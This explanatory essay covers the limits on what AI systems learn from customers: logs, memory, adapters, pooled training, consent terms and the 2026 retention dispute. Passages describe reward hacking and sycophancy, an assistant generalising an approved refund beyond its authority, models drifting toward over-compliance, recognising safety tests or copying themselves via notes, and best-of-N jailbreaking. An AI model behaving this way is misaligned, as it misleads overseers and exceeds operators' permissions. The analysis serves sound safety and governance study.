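# Limits on what AI systems learn from their customers: honesty, separation, purpose, deletion and authority

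## How an AI system learns from the customers it serves

Learning from customers means improving an AI system with the conversations people have with it, the corrections they make to its work and the results they approve. The provider is the company that builds or runs the system and could learn from its use. The customer is the person or organisation the system serves. If the customer is a firm, its staff and its own clients are the end users. A learning boundary is a rule on what the system may learn from use, where the result stays and what the provider may do with it. The system's design, a contract or a law can enforce this rule. In a recital to the EU's AI Act, reprinted by the AI Act Explorer, European lawmakers give systems that continue to "learn" after release as one reason for making providers monitor them.

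### What training changes

By default, a conversation does not change the model itself. A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, each of which sets the strength of one connection in a network of simple processing units. During training, the model produces an output, and an algorithm measures the error and adjusts the weights to reduce it.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, divides training into stages. In pre-training, developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound over weeks or months. Fine-tuning continues the training on a narrower dataset, such as a collection of radiological images. In reinforcement learning, developers reward the outputs they want and penalise the others, which makes the rewarded kind more likely. The rewards can be based on people's preferences or on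 an automatic check of a mathematical answer or a piece of code.

Training normally stops after a model is released. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, write that current language models are largely static because training on new tasks erodes their skill at old ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. So when an assistant seems to have learned something since yesterday, the change is usually in the software around the model.

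*A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi, 2026) sorts 48 ways of changing a trained model and finds that "fine-tuning" may refer to updating all the weights, updating only some layers, or training a small add-on. A provider's promise not to fine-tune on customer data therefore means little unless the provider specifies which weights the promise covers.

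### Where a lesson can stay

The simplest place for an AI system to keep what it learns from customers is a log, the stored record of what went into the system and what came out. Writing to a log is immediate and doesn't change the answers any customer gets. Logs matter because the other kinds of learning draw on them. In *Continual learning for AI agents*, Chase (2026) calls these records traces and puts them at the core of every method of improving an agent, though his company, LangChain, sells software for collecting them.

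Anyone with access can read a log, and the provider removes it by deleting it, so the relevant terms are those that set when logs are deleted. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, states in *How long do you store my data?* that it clears a conversation from its back-end systems within 30 days after a consumer deletes it. If consumers let Anthropic use their chats to improve Claude, it may keep those chats for up to five years, with names and other identifying details removed.

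For businesses that connect their own software to Claude, Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* sets a default storage period of 30 days from receipt. Some firms negotiate zero data retention, which means the provider stores no inputs or outputs once it has answered a request. But under Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, in force since June 9, 2026, the company keeps prompts and outputs from its most capable models for 30 days even for these firms, because some attacks become visible only across many requests. Staff cannot read this material by default, but a small group of approved reviewers can in certain cases, such as when an automated system flags something, and every access leaves a tamper-proof record.

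A memory store also holds text or records about past interactions, but software searches it before the assistant answers and copies relevant entries into the context, the text that the model reads along with the request. A lesson stored this morning can therefore shape the next answer without changing the model's weights.

Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, tried this on 97 simulated customer-service tasks at a bank. After each task the agent wrote one rule in a when-then form. An agent that learned only whether it had succeeded reached 1.6 times the success rate of an agent that could search the bank's policy documents but remembered nothing. With the correct sequence of actions after each failure, the figure was 2.6 times. These numbers probably flatter the method, since each task came round four times and the agent could reuse a lesson on the very task that had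 taught it. (The three also work for the company that makes the memory store.)

Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, avoided that problem by scoring each task before the agent had learned anything from it. On 109 tasks in four environments, including a code repository and a database, a model succeeded 49.4% of the time when it could reread its own earlier attempts and 28.8% of the time when it could not. Adding reinforcement learning on the weights raised the rate to 51.6%, so most of the gain came from plain text.

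Who a memory affects depends on who can search the store, so keeping it outside the model does not by itself make it private. In the system that Tablan and colleagues used, a lesson from one user becomes available to every agent connected to the same store, unless the operator splits the store into isolated domains.

People can read and edit the entries, which *Decoupling Memory from Context* (2026) counts as an advantage of external memory over learned weights. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, however, deleting a chat does not necessarily delete the memory that ChatGPT made from it. The user has to delete both, and OpenAI may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days. Telling ChatGPT not to mention a fact again leaves the source in place, and the summary that users can inspect may omit details. *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026) argues that any lasting memory needs explicit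 rules on what the system may write and retrieve, when entries expire and how deletion works.

An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes a shared model's behaviour. The provider can attach or remove it, and one base model can be used with many adapters. The usual kind, low-rank adaptation, keeps each original weight matrix W fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices, so that the layer computes with W + BA. If W has m rows and n columns, then B has m rows and r columns, A has r rows and n columns, and r is small. Training then has to set r(m + n) numbers instead of m × n. For a layer with 2,048 inputs and 2,048 outputs and r = 16, that is 65,536 numbers instead of about 4.2 million. *Heirloom* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) describes adapters for a model of 1.7 billion weights, each of which has 17.4 million weights and takes up 35 megabytes.

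If each customer has its own adapter, a lesson affects only that customer. *Separable Expert Architecture* (2026) describes a design in which training on a user's preferences changes only that user's adapter, while everything shared stays frozen. Deleting the adapter then removes what was learned from that user. Training an adapter takes longer than writing a note, but Chen and colleagues built a replacement adapter for a model of about four billion weights in 38 minutes on a phone.

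An adapter holds what a customer taught it, even though nobody can read it like a note, so deleting the customer's records does not remove what it learned. Chen and colleagues trained adapters on the film-tagging habits of 19 people. When given films from the training data, the personal models largely reproduced the tags those people had chosen. The researchers then used these models' answers to train new adapters without the original tags.

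Adapters also have practical drawbacks. Each works with only one version of its base model. *What I learned from companies training their own models* (Lorica, 2026) reports that when Thomson Reuters tried simple adapter training, its models improved at the target tasks but got worse at other things. Chase notes that a separate adapter for each user is possible in theory, but that in practice companies mostly train weights for an agent as a whole.

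Pooled learning trains one shared model on data from many customers, and any resulting changes to its weights reach all of them with the next release. Pre-training takes weeks or months. Fine-tuning is faster, and the coding tool Cursor has used a much shorter training cycle still. No one can inspect the weights to find which conversation taught the model something.

Data is hardest to remove once a model has been trained on it. Anthropic's consumer terms keep a deleted chat out of future training, but the chat remains in training runs already under way and in finished models. To remove it, a provider must retrain the model or attempt unlearning, which changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain data. Goemans and colleagues warn that continued training could also cause a model to drift into unsafe behaviour, either because someone feeds it poisoned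 data or because the new training accidentally undoes its safety training.

OpenAI and Anthropic do not train on business customers' data by default, but Anthropic may train on material that someone at a business customer reports through the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. Such a click is a feedback signal, which is anything a customer does that the provider turns into a training score. A complaint or an edit that the customer keeps can serve equally well.

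### Two rival freight brokers

A freight broker finds trucks for companies with goods to move, and earns the difference between what the shipper pays and what the trucker charges. Suppose one provider's assistant serves two brokers, A and B, who bid for the same loads. The assistant proposes a quote of $2,400 for a refrigerated load from Chicago to Atlanta, and an employee of A changes it to $2,650 because the assistant left out the fuel surcharge. She adds that A would go down to $2,200 if the shipper pushed for a lower price. Later she approves a $900 refund for a late delivery, although the assistant's usual limit is $500.

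The log holds all three facts word for word. From there they could travel further.

| | A's memory store | A's adapter | Shared weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| The corrected quote | A readable note to add the fuel surcharge | Higher quotes for A, with no visible reason | Better quotes for every broker, B included |
| The lowest price | "$2,200", open to anyone who can search the store | A pull towards $2,200 when A negotiates | Possibly a hint, in B's sessions, of where A stops |
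| The refund | A dated exception or, if the note is careless, a general rule | A readiness to give A's shippers large refunds | The same readiness with every broker's shippers |

One remark among millions of conversations may well leave no usable trace in the shared weights. But A has no way to check.

### The limits at issue

Learning stays honest if it does not make the assistant less truthful. If the provider scores the assistant by how often A's staff leave its quotes unedited, the correction to $2,650 teaches it to include the surcharge, as intended. But the assistant could also raise its score by moving an unwelcome cost to a line that a busy employee skips. This would be reward hacking, which means raising the training score without doing what the designers meant the score to measure. A related failure is sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of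 accuracy or good advice. A sycophantic assistant would have endorsed $2,650 even if the employee had added the surcharge twice.

Separation means that what the assistant learns from customer A does not reach customer B, whether as text, a hint in a quote or a change in the shared weights. One way to achieve this is to give each customer a separate store and adapter. Another is differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much any one customer's records can change a trained model.

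But keeping the price from B does not fully protect A. Suppose the provider also runs a purchasing assistant for shippers, which bargains with A knowing that A will settle for $2,200. A is then $450 worse off on the load, even though B has learned nothing. So the provider also must not use what it learned from a customer against that customer.

A's employee gave the assistant the price so that it could negotiate. Under purpose limitation, a provider may not use data collected for one stated purpose for an incompatible one, so the provider would not be allowed to put that price into a freight-rate index and sell it. Removing A's name would not be enough, because if only two brokers work the route, a buyer who knows this could still tell that the lowest price came from one of them.

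A may also drop the surcharge next spring. Under the limit of correction and deletion, A must be able to find out what the assistant has learned from it and have that information corrected or removed. This takes one edit if the information is in the memory store, and new training if it is in an adapter. If it is in the shared weights, A depends on what the provider can and will do.

The refund raises the question of authority, which is the set of actions and effects that a system's operator has permitted, not everything the system can do. The payment software might accept a $900 refund from the assistant at any time, but A had permitted only $500. The employee approved the larger amount for one shipper on one day. If the assistant turned that case into a when-then rule, as Tablan and colleagues' agent does, the rule could easily include the refund but omit that it was an exception. The assistant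 would then issue an unapproved $900 refund for the next late load. Under this last limit, the assistant may learn to use its permissions better but may not add to them without the operator's approval. Abbas and colleagues similarly describe an assistant that may draft a refund explanation but may not issue the refund without a separate check.

People who accept all of these limits can still disagree about where the learning boundary should be. Some think a provider should learn from its customers collectively, by training one shared model on data from many of them. Others think it should not learn from any customer, so that no store or model retains anything learned from a customer's use. A third group thinks it should learn about each customer separately, in a memory store or adapter that serves only that customer.

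## The case for learning from all customers together

The argument for pooled learning starts from a weakness in the usual way of training AI agents. To teach a coding model by reinforcement learning, developers build simulated workplaces, each with files, tools and a task. Copying a computer is fairly easy. Copying the person who uses it is much harder, and Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, see this as the greatest difficulty in making training resemble real use. (They work for Cursor, which published their account in 2026.)

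Developers can train another model to play the user, but where that model behaves differently from real users, the assistant learns the wrong lessons. Suppose the freight assistant practised on simulated brokers who read every line of a quote. It could learn to put the fuel surcharge in a footnote, where a real broker on the phone to a shipper would miss it. More practice with the same simulated brokers would only strengthen the habit. Training on real brokers' reactions removes this error, because the rewards then come from the people the assistant serves.

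### Cursor's five-hour training cycle

Cursor first trained on live use with Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit, and then with Composer, a model that carries out whole coding tasks. Each cycle has five steps:

1. Cursor gives users the current version of Composer, and software in the editor records how they respond.
2. Cursor collects billions of tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) from these sessions and turns the users' reactions into rewards.
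3. A training algorithm works out from the rewards how to adjust all the model's weights, and updates them.
4. Cursor runs the new version through a set of tests, including its own CursorBench, to check that nothing important has become worse.
5. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new version and starts collecting reactions to it.

The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions a day. Speed matters because reactions to an old version are a poor guide to a new one that behaves differently. Fresh data also makes Cursor less likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. The short cycle works because most sessions are still short, and users respond within an hour of a suggested edit. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become rarer but clearer as agents take on longer jobs and users judge the finished work.

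Cursor measured the effect on Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, which compares versions given to different users over the same period. Edits that stayed in the customer's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%.

These gains are modest, but the first two reflect what working programmers did, which a simulation can only approximate. Jackson and colleagues don't give the underlying rates, the number of users or the margins of error. They also don't report a comparison with a version given the same amount of extra training on simulated users. The test therefore supports the claim that learning from real use improves a model, but it doesn't show that simulation could not have produced the same gains. The measures are also similar to the reactions that Cursor rewards, and Composer twice learned to avoid bad scores without doing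 better work.

### Why one customer is not enough

The argument so far supports learning from real customers, but a provider could do that one customer at a time. The reason to pool customers' data is that individual reactions are noisy. A broker may change a good quote because she is in a hurry, or accept a bad one because she is tired. Jackson and colleagues report needing large batches of data to see any progress.

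Suppose brokers accept 70% of the assistant's quotes unedited, and a better version would raise that by a relative 2.28%, to 71.6%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this improvement, at the usual 5% threshold for a false alarm, the provider would need to observe about 12,700 quotes under each version, or 25,400 in total. A broker whose staff handle 50 quotes a day would take almost a year and a half to supply that many, while a thousand such brokers together would take roughly half a day.

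Pooling works only for lessons that the thousand brokers share. If broker A prices refrigerated loads differently from everyone else, pooling will treat that habit as noise. Jackson and colleagues are looking at ways to tailor Composer to particular organisations, though they expect to use the same live training.

A second piece of evidence comes from GitHub, the code-hosting company owned by Microsoft. GitHub first built its coding assistant, Copilot, using public data and hand-written samples. It then added records of how Microsoft employees used Copilot, and reports "meaningful improvements", including higher acceptance rates in several programming languages, but gives no figures. GitHub infers that data from a wider range of developers would help with a wider range of work, which is plausible, since Microsoft's employees are not typical of all programmers.

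Even critics of the practice accept that AI tools tend to become more accurate and useful as they train on more information. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, acknowledges this in its guide to refusing such training, *How to Opt Out of AI Tools or Training* (2026).

### Shared benefit and safety

There is also a moral argument for pooling, which is that each customer contributes a little and benefits from what everyone else contributes. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* presents shared content as a way to make models better at a customer's own problems, and more capable and safer in general. Atlassian, which makes the project-management program Jira and the document program Confluence, used to learn from a customer's data only to improve that customer's own service. On August 17, 2026, it began using such data to improve its products for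 everyone. Its *Data contribution FAQs* justify the change by the value of "richer, more diverse customer data".

The argument is easy to accept when the customers are strangers to one another. Brokers A and B, however, are rivals, so A helps a competitor when its correction teaches the assistant to include the fuel surcharge. A defender of pooling can reply that every experienced broker knows about fuel surcharges, and that A will gain as much from B's corrections. That reply doesn't apply to the $2,200 that A would accept under pressure. Atlassian tries to make this kind of distinction when it extracts phrases and topics from searches and chats. It keeps those common to many customers, such as "vacation policy", and omits rare ones that may be unique to one organisation.

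The safety argument is that providers need real conversations to recognise abuse. Anthropic told users in its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) that their chats would make its systems for detecting harmful content more accurate and less likely to flag harmless conversations. A fraudulent invoice can look much like a genuine one, and a filter needs examples of both to learn the difference.

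However, Anthropic doesn't need users' permission for all of this. *Is my data used for model training?* (Anthropic, 2026) says that the company may use conversations flagged for safety review to train the models it uses to enforce its rules, whatever the user chose. Permission therefore mainly adds unflagged conversations. These should help reduce false alarms, and some will contain abuse that the filters missed, but Anthropic can use the most obviously dangerous material without permission.

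### Notice and choice

Defenders of pooling rely on notice and choice. They hold that a provider may pool customers' data only if it first explains the use and offers a way to refuse, and that customers who don't refuse count as having agreed.

Anthropic's terms of August 28, 2025 replaced a stricter rule, which allowed the company to train on consumers' chats only if a user had opted in or reported the material, or a safety review had flagged it. Existing users of the Free, Pro and Max plans saw a pop-up asking whether Anthropic could use their chats and coding sessions to improve Claude. They had until October 8 to answer, and after that they had to choose before they could continue. For users who agreed, five-year storage applied only to new chats and old ones they resumed. Users could change their answer at any time. The terms did not apply to Anthropic's commercial services, including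 Claude for Work, Claude for Government, Claude for Education and the API, through which firms connect their own software to Claude.

The substance is unchanged in late 2026. Anthropic's current wording, dated March 16, 2026, also excludes "incognito" chats and the raw content of connected services such as Google Drive, unless the user copies that content into the conversation. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, which covers changes up to July 8, 2026, repeats that consumers control whether their conversations are used to improve its models.

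Other providers make a similar distinction between individuals and organisations. OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on* describes data sharing on its personal plans as "enabled for you by default", with a switch to turn it off. GitHub began training on individual Copilot users' data on April 24, 2026, a month after its *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) gave notice. Cursor's *Privacy and data* describes Privacy Mode as on by default for teams, while individuals switch it on themselves. When it is off, Cursor may train on prompts, code and editing actions, according to wording captured in September 2026 by ConductAtlas, which records companies' terms.

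| Product | May train on use unless the customer acts | Does not train on use by default |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Free, Plus, Pro | Business, Enterprise, Edu, API |
| Claude | Free, Pro, Max | Team, Enterprise, API |
| GitHub Copilot | Free, Pro, Pro+ | Business, Enterprise |
| Cursor | Individual accounts | Team accounts |
| Jira and Confluence | Metadata on every plan; written content on Free and Standard | Written content on Premium and Enterprise |

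Atlassian is the exception in the table because most of its customers are organisations. It uses "metadata" to mean measurements such as the complexity of a page, along with the common phrases described above.

Google lets Gemini app users choose whether their activity improves its AI, but says this setting does not govern its use of chats to create anonymised data for improving its services. AI Policy Log's *AI opt-out checker*, which compares vendors' official pages, found that 15 of 27 tools trained on user data by default on December 2, 2026, including Gemini, Grok, Meta AI, Mistral, DeepSeek and Perplexity. Nine did not, including Microsoft Copilot, Slack and Notion, and for the other three it depended on a setting.

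### What a default setting proves

If a user leaves a switch on, the provider can't tell whether she agreed, didn't care or never saw it. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, read Anthropic's change as a move from asking permission to assuming it. Anthropic did at least make existing users answer. But the answer was already set to yes, and eMarketer, a market-research firm, reported privacy experts' warning that such toggles undermine choice. (Whether a preset switch counts as consent in law is a separate question.)

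Defenders can reply that refusing is easy and carries no penalty. GitHub kept the setting of everyone who had already opted out of its earlier data collection, and promises that people who refuse will keep full use of Copilot's features. Defenders can also argue that if providers trained only on data from volunteers, the data would overrepresent enthusiasts, and the gap between training and real use would reopen. This is a good reason to want the default on, because the data is more useful when people don't have to decide, but it doesn't show that they agreed.

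The first reply also fails where customers cannot refuse. Atlassian's *Data practices built for responsible AI* states that only Enterprise customers can turn off the contribution of metadata; organisations on Free, Standard and Premium plans cannot. Telling those organisations about the practice without letting them refuse conflicts with the EFF's view that people should always be able to opt out of training. Atlassian says it removes names and email addresses and combines the data across customers before using it. It also promises to retrain its models when a customer who can opt out does so, which goes further than Anthropic, whose finished models keep what they learned. GitLab (2026), a competitor that stands to gain from customers' unease, says it does not train on customer data on any plan.

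Consent also depends on the customer knowing who will receive the data and on what terms. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor on August 14, 2026 (Cursor, 2026), and by the end of November the product had become Grok Build, according to *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026). A programmer who had agreed to help train a small company's coding model was now dealing with the maker of Grok. Four days after the purchase, Constantin (2026) reported in *Cursor Origin is on by default, and its data terms are missing* that Cursor had turned on a new code-hosting service for paying customers without publishing any data terms for it. Notice and choice cannot justify using data from a service without published terms.

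Excluding business customers causes a different problem. Providers have good reason to exclude them, because firms hold secrets that belong to their clients and bargain hard over their data. In November 2026, for instance, Anthropic softened its storage rules for its most capable models and let enterprise customers keep prompts and responses on their own servers (Bonifacic, 2026, *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*). But most providers decide what to exclude by the type of account rather than the content. If A's employee works out a quote on her personal Claude plan, the $2,200 falls under the consumer terms, and A has had no say. GitHub partly closes this gap by also excluding work in enterprise-owned repositories.

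The exclusion also weakens the technical argument, because a model that learns from individuals and then serves firms faces the mismatch that live training was supposed to remove. Providers can reduce the mismatch by learning from their own staff, as GitHub does with Microsoft employees, or by persuading firms to opt in. Neither helps a freight broker much unless other freight brokers opt in.

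## The case for not learning from customers at all

A freight broker has good reason not to opt in, even if the provider promises to remove the broker's name from everything it collects. *Customer data for AI use* (Brown, 2026) describes a manufacturer that gives an AI provider access to twenty years of equipment-failure records, quality reports and troubleshooting guides. Before training on them, the provider removes employees' names, customer identifiers and serial numbers. That may solve most of the privacy problem, but the system can still learn which failures the manufacturer takes seriously, what tends to come before them and which repairs have worked.

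A manufacturer's rival could gain a great deal from knowing that a certain combination of vibration, temperature and maintenance history tends to come three weeks before a machine fails, though it would gain little from the record of a single failure. The pattern contains no names and may show up only across thousands of records. The manufacturer's categories can also be revealing, because they reflect years of decisions about which distinctions matter.

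Brown, who writes on technology law, calls the result a "knowledge leak". The rival uses the provider's improved system, which now detects the same early warnings, without ever receiving a document. A contract can state that the manufacturer owns its data and that the provider must delete it when the contract ends, but deleting the records doesn't remove what a shared model has learned from them.

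Suppose broker A has learned over ten years which warehouses keep trucks waiting, and adds $150 to its quotes for loads going there. If the provider removes A's name from those quotes, the $150 remains, and a shared model trained on them could lead broker B's assistant to add the same amount for the same warehouses. Atlassian's method of leaving out rare phrases might not prevent this, because the warehouses and prices are ordinary entries and only the connection between them is A's own.

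Brown's manufacturer is hypothetical, and he doesn't cite a case in which a rival gained in this way. Pooled training also tends to treat one firm's habits as noise, so a model may not learn a small broker's know-how. A large archive is different. Brown points to Google's proposed $10 million purchase of Spirit Airlines' business data, which includes years of internal communications and operating records without identifying details. Google has said that the data could help it train AI models, so it evidently expects the records to be useful even without those details.

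### Testing a model that keeps changing

Freezing a model's weights at release also keeps its safety test results relevant. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes how developers usually train a model, freeze its weights, test it and then release it. Testers and customers therefore use the same model, and the results hold until the next version. If the weights keep changing during use, the results describe a model that customers no longer have.

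The Initiative gives the example of a coding assistant that refuses to explain an attack technique. The user objects that she is a security professional, and most people who say this are telling the truth. If the assistant trains on users' satisfaction, it learns to give in when someone objects, and over thousands of conversations it refuses less and less. This happens without anyone attacking it, through lessons that each looked reasonable. The assistant might also learn to recognise safety tests and behave more carefully during them.

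Subramani, Arike and colleagues give a more detailed version of the argument in *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, a forum post in their series *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*. They argue that learning after release could change a model's goals as well as its skills. Before release, developers choose the training tasks and can remove those that reward bad behaviour. After release, the tasks come from customers' work, which no one has selected with safety in mind. People can change in such conditions too, as when staff whose pay depends on billable hours become less honest about their time. A freight assistant that learns from closed deals would have a similar incentive to mislead shippers.

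A system that remembers its own reasoning may also revise its goals. If its developers want it to be both helpful and honest, it will meet cases where the two conflict, and it may settle them by ranking one above the other. If it remembers that ranking, rather than losing it when the conversation ends, the ranking can affect every later conversation, and copies of the model that share a memory can pass it on to one another. Subramani and colleagues acknowledge that several other researchers disagree with them about what would trigger such a change.

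Testers would struggle to keep up with a system that learns from its customers. Automated tools can put a model through thousands of scenarios before release, but an assistant that has worked for A for six months has a long chain of connected experiences that testers can't easily invent in advance. They could test the changed system at regular intervals, but this would be expensive. Chan also warned, in the 2026 conference talk *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting*, that many methods of evaluating and aligning AI assume a single model that doesn't change.

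How much this matters depends on the kind of learning. Subramani and colleagues call updates bounded if they cannot take the system arbitrarily far from the version developers tested. They separately ask whether people can read the updates. A page of plain-text notes is both bounded and readable, because a reviewer can see what the assistant has learned and can restore the tested system by deleting the notes. Continual training of all the weights can be unbounded and opaque. Both properties are matters of degree, and researchers may be able to interpret some changes to weights. But an agent that learns through text could copy its files elsewhere and so reproduce itself without stealing any weights.

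Subramani and colleagues are cautiously optimistic that tests before release will be good enough for bounded, text-based learning. The argument is therefore much stronger against continual changes to shared weights than against a short list of notes. It is also a forecast, because neither they nor the Oxford group report an experiment of their own in which a released model drifted like this. Learning could also help safety, because developers could quickly retrain a system that misbehaved, and readable memories would give them more to monitor.

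The argument also does not rule out learning from customers in batches, if the provider freezes and tests each new version before release. Cursor does roughly this with Composer. But its whole cycle takes about five hours, so an outside body would barely have time to examine one version before the next replaced it.

### Keeping data and training on it

Zero data retention is a separate commitment from keeping the model fixed. A provider can keep a log for 30 days and never train on it. It could also, in principle, train on a conversation as it happens and then discard the text, keeping its promise about storage while still passing on customer A's know-how. A customer that wants to prevent both storage and training needs a promise about each.

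OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) promises not to store or train on data from eligible firms that connect their own software to OpenAI's models, though these firms can opt in to training. The storage promise excludes images that may show child sexual abuse, which the law requires OpenAI to report.

When a provider stores nothing, its customers rely less on what it does later. It can't later decide to train on a log that doesn't exist, and no one can steal that log. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* describes how, when The New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright, a judge ordered the company to keep its chat logs, including conversations that users had deleted. According to OpenAI, the order did not affect its zero-retention customers because it had never stored their data.

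However, Anthropic's *API and data retention* lists features that its original zero-retention arrangement, now called Legacy ZDR, doesn't cover. For example, Anthropic keeps batch jobs for 29 days and uploaded files until they expire or the customer deletes them. It also warns customers not to rely on its software to block these features. If A's software sends the night's quotes as a batch, Anthropic will store them despite the agreement.

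### The dispute of 2026

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the first models under its 30-day storage rule, which also applied to customers who used them through other companies' clouds. The company wanted the data to expose attacks that run across many requests, detect new jailbreaks (tricks for getting around a model's safeguards) and reduce false alarms. It promised not to train new Claude models on the data or use it for anything unrelated to safety. That wording would still allow Anthropic to train the separate filters that detect misuse.

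Customers who had paid for zero retention now had to give it up to use the new models. Anthropic could also keep material for up to two years if its filters flagged it. By June 10 Microsoft was limiting its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers studied the terms, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Plans to Tweak Data Retention Rules After Enterprise Concerns*. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI systems on private questions, declined to run its verified tests of Fable 5 because it didn't want to expose the questions.

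Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes an August risk report in which Anthropic conceded that requiring data logs would be unpopular and could hurt its business, "especially if competitors do not follow", but called the rule essential. On August 19, OpenAI instead previewed Private Safety Processing, in which software looks for patterns across a customer's requests and reports only the type and severity of any problem to OpenAI.

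Anthropic announced its replacement policy on September 1. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system the company designed with more than 100 customers. Customers can keep the monitoring data in their own cloud storage, under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's software scans a rolling window of this data and sends any alerts to the customer's staff, so no Anthropic employee has to read the data. The company also said it had never trained on enterprise data without explicit permission and never would.

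The dispute continued after the announcement. On September 14 The Information published *Anthropic Data Fears Prompt Nvidia, Palantir and Booz Allen to Restrict Model Use*, which Reuters summarised in *Palantir, Nvidia curb AI model use over data fears, The Information reports* (2026). Nvidia was limiting Anthropic's models to less sensitive tasks and using its own Nemotron models for internal work. Booz Allen Hamilton, a government contractor, had barred employees from using Anthropic's commercial model for proprietary cybersecurity work. Palantir, which sells data-analysis software, wanted irrevocable guarantees that no data would be retained before it would offer the models through its products. OpenAI faced similar scrutiny over claims that it might have trained on user data to help solve a mathematics problem.

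None of this shows that Anthropic trained on a customer's data. The report relied on unnamed sources, and some of the restrictions may have begun before the September announcement. But Palantir had a reason to ask for something irrevocable, because the June rule had overridden an arrangement firms already depended on. The terms can change again. While the new system rolls out, eligible customers may use the Fable models with zero retention for their own internal applications, but Anthropic's *Covered Models* lets the company change or withdraw this option. OpenAI reserves the right, in its developer documentation, to make models ineligible for zero retention. Neither company can recover data it never stored, but either could make a firm choose between keeping its own confidentiality rules and using the newest model.

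By early December the companies' documents described four arrangements. None of them permits training on customers' content without permission.

| Arrangement | Where prompts and outputs stay | Who can review flagged content |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Legacy ZDR (not normally available for its most capable models) | Nowhere after the response, with exceptions for flagged content and legal duties | Depends on the exception |
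| Anthropic, 30-day rule | With Anthropic or the cloud provider | Approved Anthropic reviewers |
| Anthropic, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | In the customer's cloud storage | The customer's staff |
| OpenAI, Private Safety Processing | In the customer's storage, or on OpenAI's servers under the customer's keys | The customer's staff |

These newer systems change what zero retention means. Anthropic explains that under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, "not stored" means not stored by Anthropic. The text is still kept in the customer's account, and the provider's software reads it. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* points out that keeping employees away from data is different from keeping a company's systems away from it. When it was published, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had explained how its software would read the data or published an independent audit.

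The promise not to train also does not cover anonymised metadata, which both companies collect to improve their products, according to Reuters. Brown's objection applies to this metadata only if it reveals how a customer works, and a count of requests would hardly do that.

### What storing nothing costs

Anthropic had a serious reason for the June rule. In best-of-N jailbreaking, an attack that Anthropic describes, someone submits the same forbidden request in hundreds of slightly different wordings, hoping that the filter will miss one. Suppose a filter wrongly lets through one variation in 500, and each attempt is independent. An attacker who sends 300 variations has a 45% chance of success, and one who sends 1,000 has 86%. Software that checks each request and immediately discards it can't compare the variations.

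A provider could catch the crudest attempts by counting refusals on each account, without keeping any text. That wouldn't work if the attacker used many accounts, or if each request looked innocent. Axios reported OpenAI's example of a user who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and, in another, about remote access or what security tools can detect. Customers can be victims too. Anthropic has seen misuse that involved stolen enterprise credentials, and if a thief were using A's account, A would want someone to notice.

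Anthropic reports substantial evidence of attempted misuse, but does not say in its announcements how many attacks it could detect only from stored data. It also let some customers use Fable with zero retention before the replacement was ready, although it had called retention essential. The risk from those customers may be small, since Anthropic selects them and can withdraw the option, but if so, it had less reason to impose the rule on them in June.

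Keeping the logs with the customer reduces the conflict between privacy and detection, but gives the customer more work. A regulated firm must now staff its own alert queue, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out. A bank can do that more easily than a small freight broker. Alerts to the customer also help little if the customer is the attacker. OpenAI's system partly deals with this, because OpenAI learns the type of activity and can decide whether to act.

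All of this is a reason to keep data for a while, but not to train Claude or ChatGPT on it. A provider could compare a month of requests to find an attack, then delete them without changing the model.

### Repeating the same mistake

The argument against fixed models is that they don't improve with use. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes a coding assistant that still makes the same mistake on a team's code after a hundred corrections. Similarly, a fixed assistant at broker A would keep leaving the fuel surcharge out of every quote. If A handles 50 quotes a day and its staff miss one omission in a hundred, a quote that is too low goes out every two days on average.

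A defender of fixed models can reply that A should write the rule down itself. Every request from A's software could contain an instruction to include the surcharge, and the provider would neither store the lesson nor change the model. The lesson would also be readable, and A could delete it at any time. The provider could still improve its next model with data from paid testers and its own staff.

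A written instruction works for a rule that someone at A can state, but less well for the judgement that an experienced broker shows in hundreds of small edits and has never put into words. Even with the surcharge, someone at A has to notice the pattern, write the instruction and remember to update it when the pricing changes.

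## The case for learning about each customer separately

If the assistant could learn the judgement of Broker A's staff from their edits and keep it in a memory store or adapter that serves only A, the staff would not have to put that judgement into words. The assistant would improve with use, and A could inspect, detach or destroy what it had learned. The central claim for separate learning is that if no customer's data ever enters the shared weights, what the system learned from a customer can be removed by deleting a file.

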